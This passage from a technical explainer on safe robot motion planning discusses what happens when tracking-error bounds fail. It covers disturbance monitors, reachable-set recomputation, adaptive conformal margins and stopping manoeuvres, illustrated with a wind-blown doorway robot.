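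An error above the bound removes the guarantee but does not always cause a collision, because the plan may be less demanding than the worst one. On a straight path through the middle of the doorway, for example, a crosswind of 0.4 m/s pushes the robot 0.2 m sideways, and the robot still clears the post by 0.15 m.

In a 0.6 m/s wind, the robot would have to move at 1.1 m/s through the air to keep up with a plan that heads into the wind at the planner's full speed, but its limit is 1 m/s. If it starts with no tracking error, it is 0.5 m behind after 1.2 seconds. From then on the command stays at its limit, and the gap grows by 0.1 m every second for as long as the plan and the wind continue.

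Designers could assume a stronger wind from the start. *Safe Returning FaSTrack with Robust Control Lyapunov-Value Functions* (2024) describes how a larger disturbance set makes the system more robust but widens the bound, leaving the planner fewer paths to choose from. If the doorway robot's designers allowed for 0.4 m/s, the planner would enlarge each post by 0.6 m and find no way through, even on a calm day.

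### What still holds outside the bound

Suppose a gust pushes a robot outside its tracking-error bound, and the wind then returns to its assumed range. Whether the robot will return to within the bound depends on how the engineers proved it.

Chen and colleagues prove that every level set of FaSTrack's value function V is invariant, so the level set through the robot's current relative state gives a new, larger bound. If the assumptions hold again and the optimal controller is running, a robot at level 0.45 stays at or below 0.45. The planner has to enlarge the obstacles to match the new bound, and the current plan may already pass too close to an obstacle.

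This does not guarantee a return to the smaller bound. If the doorway robot's top speed is 0.6 m/s, the same speed at which the plan and the wind can move away from it, the robot can keep the gap from growing but can never close it against the worst plan and wind. The larger bound also requires a level set that lies entirely inside the grid used to solve the game.

When the bound grows over time, the robot's relative state after an excursion may be outside the bound at every time τ, and the algorithm of Chen and colleagues has no step for this case. For the slow doorway robot with a 10-second horizon, the bound grows from zero to 1 m, so a robot 1.2 m from its plan is outside it at every τ. The engineers can instead use a higher level of the same value function, which gives a bound of 1.2 m now and 2.2 m after ten seconds.

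A storage function can guarantee that the error returns to the bound if the function decreases everywhere outside it. Li and colleagues impose this stronger condition when they train the controller and bound together, and prove that the error then approaches the set where S ≤ 1 from any starting point. The doorway robot has this property. Once the wind has dropped to 0.1 m/s, an error of 0.45 m shrinks to within 1 cm of the bound in 1.4 seconds, even if the plan keeps moving away from the robot at full speed.

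Li and colleagues' proof does not limit how long the return takes, and it requires the condition to hold for every error the robot passes through. Their solver checks the condition only within a chosen search domain. With δ = 0.01 in their formula for S, a search up to size 10 is enough to prove the bound, but the solver may have to search up to size 20 to guarantee a return from S = 4. For many machines the condition cannot hold everywhere. For example, a hopping robot that has leaned too far will fall whatever its motors do.

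If the engineers checked the storage function only on the edge of the set, as Singh and colleagues do, the proof doesn't cover errors outside it. Suppose a learned controller for the doorway robot follows u = −2e up to an error of 0.35 m, but never commands more than 0.5 m/s beyond that, because its training data contained no larger errors. The 0.3 m bound is still valid. But if a gust pushes the error to 0.4 m, the plan's motion and an ordinary wind can keep increasing it indefinitely.

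Contraction proofs guarantee that the error shrinks back toward the bound at a known rate, as long as the robot stays in the region where the contraction inequality holds. The rate may be slow. At the 0.1 per second that Harapanahalli and colleagues verified for their quadrotor, the excess error takes 23 seconds to fall to a tenth of its initial value. Funnels and reachable sets computed for a single plan give no such guarantee, unless the robot is inside the inlet of another funnel.

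Statistical tubes don't describe what happens after the error exceeds the bound either. In the example with 199 calibration runs, nine runs had errors larger than the bound. If conditions are unchanged, a new run that exceeds the bound has a 90% chance of staying within the largest of those nine errors. This roughly indicates how far such a run might stray, but not whether the robot will return. If the run exceeded the bound because conditions changed, the 90% figure no longer applies.

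### Detecting a failed assumption

The simplest monitor compares the tracking error with the bound and raises an alarm when the error gets close. But a large error can be normal. The doorway robot trails a fast plan by 0.25 m even in still air. An alarm set at 0.25 m would therefore sound during normal operation, while one set at 0.3 m would sound only after the bound had failed.

A better monitor estimates the disturbance itself. The doorway robot obeys x′ = u + d, so its computer can subtract the commanded velocity u from the measured velocity x′ to find the wind velocity d. The monitor can then react to a wind of 0.4 m/s before the error grows.

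Measurement noise limits how quickly a forbidden wind can be distinguished from a permitted one. If each position measurement may be off by 1 cm, a velocity calculated from two positions 0.1 seconds apart can be wrong by 0.2 m/s, which is too much to distinguish the two winds. With positions 0.2 seconds apart, the error is at most 0.1 m/s, so a wind of 0.4 m/s measures at least 0.3 m/s, while a permitted wind measures at most 0.2 m/s.

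If the robot starts with no tracking error and its plan takes it into the new wind, the error reaches the 0.3 m bound after 0.55 seconds, so the alarm comes in time. But if the robot is already trailing a fast plan by 0.25 m when the wind rises, the error exceeds the bound after 0.14 seconds, slightly before the alarm.

*Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of monitor on simulated quadcopters. The computer measures the disturbance at each state the quadcopter visits and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the disturbance at other states and the uncertainty of each prediction. These predictions set the assumed range at each state, which should contain 99.7% of disturbances. A measurement outside this range triggers a response.

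Such a monitor sometimes raises a false alarm. If ordinary measurements fall outside the range 0.3% of the time and the computer takes ten measurements a second, the monitor will raise a false alarm about every 33 seconds. Herbert and colleagues saw their quadcopter occasionally retreat because of noise alone.

The disturbance estimate also doesn't distinguish between a weak motor, a wrong model and a headwind, which can all make the robot slower than expected. This is often acceptable, since the response may be the same. A wrong position estimate, however, corrupts the measured tracking error and can corrupt the disturbance estimate too. Detecting it requires independent information, such as the signal quality that aircraft use to monitor their navigation error.

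For a statistical tube, the monitor has to distinguish chance exceedances from changed conditions. With 95% coverage per run, one exceedance in ten runs is unremarkable. Three or more would occur only about 1% of the time if the coverage were still 95%, so they are good evidence that something has changed, but this evidence arrives only after the robot has left its tube at least three times.

### Restarting or slowing the plan

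After the error exceeds the bound, the planner can choose a new planned state close to the robot, as it does at the start of a run. It can do this for the doorway robot at any time before the robot touches a post. If the robot's centre is 0.2 m from the post, the planner can put the new planned point 0.3 m from the robot, on the side away from the post. This may not work for a machine with mass, because a nearby planned state is not enough if the machine is moving too fast.

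Restarting removes the error without fixing its cause, and it can make matters worse. The controller u = −2e resists the wind only when there is an error to correct. Suppose the planner resets the planned point to the robot's position every 0.3 seconds while the plan heads into a 0.4 m/s wind. The robot is blown back about 5 cm between restarts. It never gets more than about 0.2 m from its plan, so the tracking error looks acceptable even though the robot is drifting backwards. If the planner had not restarted the plan, the robot would have settled 0.45 m behind it and moved forward at 0.5 m/s.

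Reducing the planned speed addresses the cause, because the bound depends on the sum of the planned speed and the wind speed. In a wind of 0.4 m/s, the doorway robot stays within 0.3 m if the planned speed is no more than 0.2 m/s. In a wind of 0.6 m/s, the planned speed must be zero, and in stronger wind no planned speed can preserve the bound.

The learned value function of Jeong and colleagues takes the planner's limits as an input, so it can supply the bound for a slower plan immediately. Those limits don't describe the wind, so a different wind speed would need another input or a new calculation. An existing error also takes time to shrink. If the robot is 0.45 m behind when the plan slows to 0.2 m/s, it needs about 1.4 seconds to come within 1 cm of the old bound, which is too long if the plan has just turned a corner next to a wall.

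### Reachable sets prepared for other conditions

Engineers can also prepare for changed conditions in advance. In *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) train one network for a range of conditions. They treat each quantity that might change, such as wind strength or turning ability, as an extra state that stays constant during the calculation. The network learns a value function of both the real and the extra states. When conditions change, the computer enters the new values into the network and immediately gets the matching unsafe set and safety controller.

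In the main example, one vehicle tries to collide with another, and both move at 0.75 m/s. The unsafe set contains every relative state from which the pursuer can force a collision. The evading vehicle can normally turn at 5 radians per second, but an engine failure cuts this to 2.5, below the pursuer's 3. Training for this problem took an hour and a quarter, slightly longer than training for a single turning limit.

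When the engine fails, the unsafe set grows to include the evader's current state. A controller that uses the updated set starts to dodge immediately, which holds off the collision until the engine recovers, and the evader narrowly escapes. A controller that still uses the original set treats the state as safe, so it keeps heading for its goal. It reacts only when it reaches the edge of that smaller set, and the vehicles collide.

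The faster update changed the outcome but did not restore the guarantee. Once the evader was inside the new unsafe set, a perfect pursuer could have forced a collision if the engine had stayed broken. Switching to a prepared set is guaranteed to help only if the machine's state is already safe under the new conditions. A planner can arrange this by allowing for the harsher conditions in advance, but it must then keep wider margins all the time.

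In another simulation by Borquez and colleagues, a landing pad at sea drifts while a rocket descends towards it. The rocket lands when its controller takes the pad's position as an input and misses when the controller assumes a fixed pad. The largest example has nine states and three adjustable collision distances, far too many to compute on a grid. All the results come from simulations, and Borquez and colleagues give no formal guarantee for the learned sets. They leave uncertain parameters, and changes that the chosen parameters can't describe, to future work. For example, if the network covers wind but not a broken propeller, no input value correctly describes the broken propeller.

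### Recomputing during the run

If nobody prepared for the new conditions, the computer can solve the game again. Solving it from the beginning usually takes too long, so Herbert and colleagues start from the old value function, a method called a warm start. The new value function is often similar, in which case the calculation needs fewer steps to converge. Earlier work by Herbert and others had proved that a warm start gives either the exact answer or one that errs on the safe side. Herbert and colleagues save more time by first solving the problem on a coarse grid and then refining the result on a fine one.

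For a ten-state quadcopter model split into three independent parts, updating the value function from scratch took 11,288 seconds, or just over three hours. The warm start reduced this to 22 minutes, and the coarse grid to about two minutes. During a simulated flight, with other programs running on the same computer, an update took 206.6 seconds on average.

To stay safe in the meantime, the quadcopter retreats to a smaller level set of the old value function, where the measured disturbances still satisfy the old assumption. This works because the simulated wind blows in only one part of the room. If the wind rose everywhere, no smaller level set would satisfy the assumption, and the quadcopter would have no region proven safe.

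These level sets describe where the quadcopter can fly without leaving the room, not how far it can stray from a plan. A tracking-error bound usually does not depend on absolute position, so shrinking a level set of the error would not move the robot out of the wind, and the planner would have to guide it to calmer air.

Herbert and colleagues also tested a simpler model with only height and vertical speed, in which a learned controller followed a path up and down. The quadcopter had to stay between 0.35 and 2.8 m above the ground. The safety calculation allowed for disturbances of up to 0.3 m/s², but a fan on the floor then pushed the quadcopter at around 3 m/s² near the ground. The monitor detected this, the quadcopter stayed away from the floor, and the computer updated the safe set in 0.71 seconds, compared with 2.43 seconds to compute it from scratch. The new set allowed lower flight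 near the floor because the fan's upward push helped keep the quadcopter off the ground.

The faster calculation barely shortened the quadcopter's wait before resuming its path, because most of that time went into collecting data and fitting the Gaussian process. A recomputed bound also depends on this statistical model, so it holds with high probability rather than certainty. Even 0.71 seconds may be too long for a robot about to enter a doorway.

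### Learning the disturbance set from data

A different approach starts with a small disturbance set and enlarges it whenever a disturbance falls outside it. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC* (Gao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for machines with linear equations. The engineers first supply a cautious set that is sure to contain every disturbance. The computer then finds a smaller set that contains all the disturbances measured so far. After every time step, it calculates the latest disturbance from the measured motion and, if necessary, enlarges the smaller set to include it. The planner uses the updated set to calculate the tube.

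The small set comes with a statistical guarantee. Let k be the number of states plus the number of sides of the cautious set. If the computer starts with at least

1.58 (k + ln(1/δ)) / ε

independent samples, then with probability 1 − δ, a new disturbance falls outside the learned set with a probability of at most ε.

Gao and colleagues test this on a simulated car that follows another car at a fixed distance. With 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05, ε is 1.7% per time step, so the chance that at least one disturbance falls outside the initial set over 100 steps could be as high as 83%. The planner still found a valid command at every step in all 100 simulated runs, even in runs that began with only 100 samples. The learned tube also let the car start from states that the cautious tube ruled out, but computing time rose from 0.03 to 0.24 seconds per step.

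Continual updating does not protect this method against disturbances outside the cautious set, because the learned set can never grow beyond it. If such a disturbance occurs, the update has no solution, which at least gives a clear alarm. The guarantee also assumes that all disturbances come from the same distribution, so it does not cover a calm morning followed by a windy afternoon. Even within the cautious set, the method detects a stronger disturbance only after it has moved the robot.

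### Cancelling the wind

An adaptive controller uses the estimated disturbance to correct its commands. For the doorway robot, the rule becomes

u = −2e − d̂,

where d̂ is the estimated wind. If the estimate is right, the wind drops out of the error equation and only the plan's motion remains. The bound is then 0.25 m in any steady wind of up to 0.5 m/s, smaller than the original bound for a wind of 0.1 m/s.

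Errors in the estimate act as a new disturbance. Suppose a wind of 0.4 m/s starts suddenly and the estimate catches up at a rate of 5 per second, so its error falls by 63% every 0.2 seconds. The wind then pushes the robot at most another 4 cm off course, compared with 20 cm without the correction. If the wind instead reverses direction, the old correction briefly pushes the robot the wrong way and the extra error roughly doubles, to 9 cm. A faster estimate reduces these errors but passes more measurement noise to the motors.

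The rule doesn't help when the motor is already at its limit. In a 0.6 m/s headwind, following the plan at full speed still requires 1.1 m/s, which is 0.1 m/s more than the motor can deliver, however accurate the wind estimate is. Cancellation also doesn't give a bound by itself. To calculate how wrong the estimate can be, the engineers need a limit on how fast the wind can change.

### Widening the margin after each miss

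Statistical tubes can adapt without a model of the machine. Adaptive conformal inference sets the margin from past prediction errors, then adjusts it after every step. If aₖ is the share of past errors that the margin may leave out at step k, the rule is

aₖ₊₁ = aₖ + γ(α − mₖ),

where α is the target miss rate, γ is a step size, and mₖ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10%, each miss widens the margin by as much as nine correct predictions narrow it. If misses are more frequent than one in ten, the margin keeps widening until they become rarer. This holds for any sequence of errors, so the calibration data need not resemble later conditions.

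Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, point out that this rule makes the same adjustment after a near miss as after a disaster. They replace mₖ with mₖ(1 + βc), where c is the cost of the safety violation, between 0 and 1, and β is the weight given to that cost. A costly violation therefore widens the margin much more. In the long run, the rate of safety violations is at most α and the average cost is at most α/β.

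They compare the two rules in four simulated control problems in which the best performance lies close to the safety limit. The table shows the share of time steps with a safety violation in one of these problems, where a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill.

| Target miss rate | Violations with the standard rule | Violations with the cost-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.4% | 4.9% |
| 30% | 14.7% | 3.3% |
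| 10% | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

The cost-aware rule was safer at every target but performed slightly worse. In a second problem, the equations of motion changed during the run and the system left the safe region under both rules. It recovered after one violation with the cost-aware rule, but had ten violations over the same period with the standard rule.

These rules control averages over a long run and widen the margin only after a miss. At a 10% target, 1,000 violations in 10,000 steps would satisfy the theorem, and they could come close together. With a step size of 0.01, the standard rule can take more than 100 misses in a row to go from its narrowest margin to its widest. With β = 10 and misses of the highest cost, the cost-aware rule takes about ten. This delay may be acceptable if a violation means drifting briefly out of a lane, but if a robot hits a doorframe on the first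 miss, the wider margin comes too late to prevent the collision.

Wu and colleagues' theorem also assumes that some command always satisfies the current margin. They suggest that a recovery manoeuvre, such as emergency braking or hovering, can provide such a command. This manoeuvre has to be safe under the worst uncertainty, so it still needs a proven bound.

### Stopping

Stopping the plan is a good response for the doorway robot. Suppose the robot is trailing a fast plan by 0.25 m when the wind rises to 0.4 m/s, and the monitor raises the alarm 0.2 seconds later. By then the error is 0.32 m. If the planned point stops at once, only the wind still pushes the robot away from it, and the error falls towards 0.2 m, having exceeded the bound by less than 2 cm.

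This works because the planning model can stop instantly and the robot has no inertia. A real machine needs space to stop, and it has to track the stopping motion like any other plan. At 1.25 m/s, a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² travels another 0.78 m. The fault that pushed the error past the bound may also lengthen this distance. If the motors have lost half their strength, for example, it doubles to 1.56 m.

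If the planned state cannot stop instantly, the planner can attach a stopping manoeuvre to every plan and check the manoeuvre's tube against the obstacles before the robot sets off. This tube should allow for stronger winds and weaker motors than the tube for normal driving, because the robot will use the manoeuvre when the normal assumptions have failed.

Some machines cannot stand still. A hopping robot has to keep hopping to stay upright. A quadrotor can hover, but in a strong wind it needs much of its available tilt to stay in place. The small plane of Singh and colleagues cannot turn in a radius smaller than 30 m, so the closest it can come to stopping is to fly in a circle 60 m across. Allowing for its tracking error and half its wingspan on each side, it needs a clear area about 70 m wide, and the planner must have that area's location stored before anything goes wrong.
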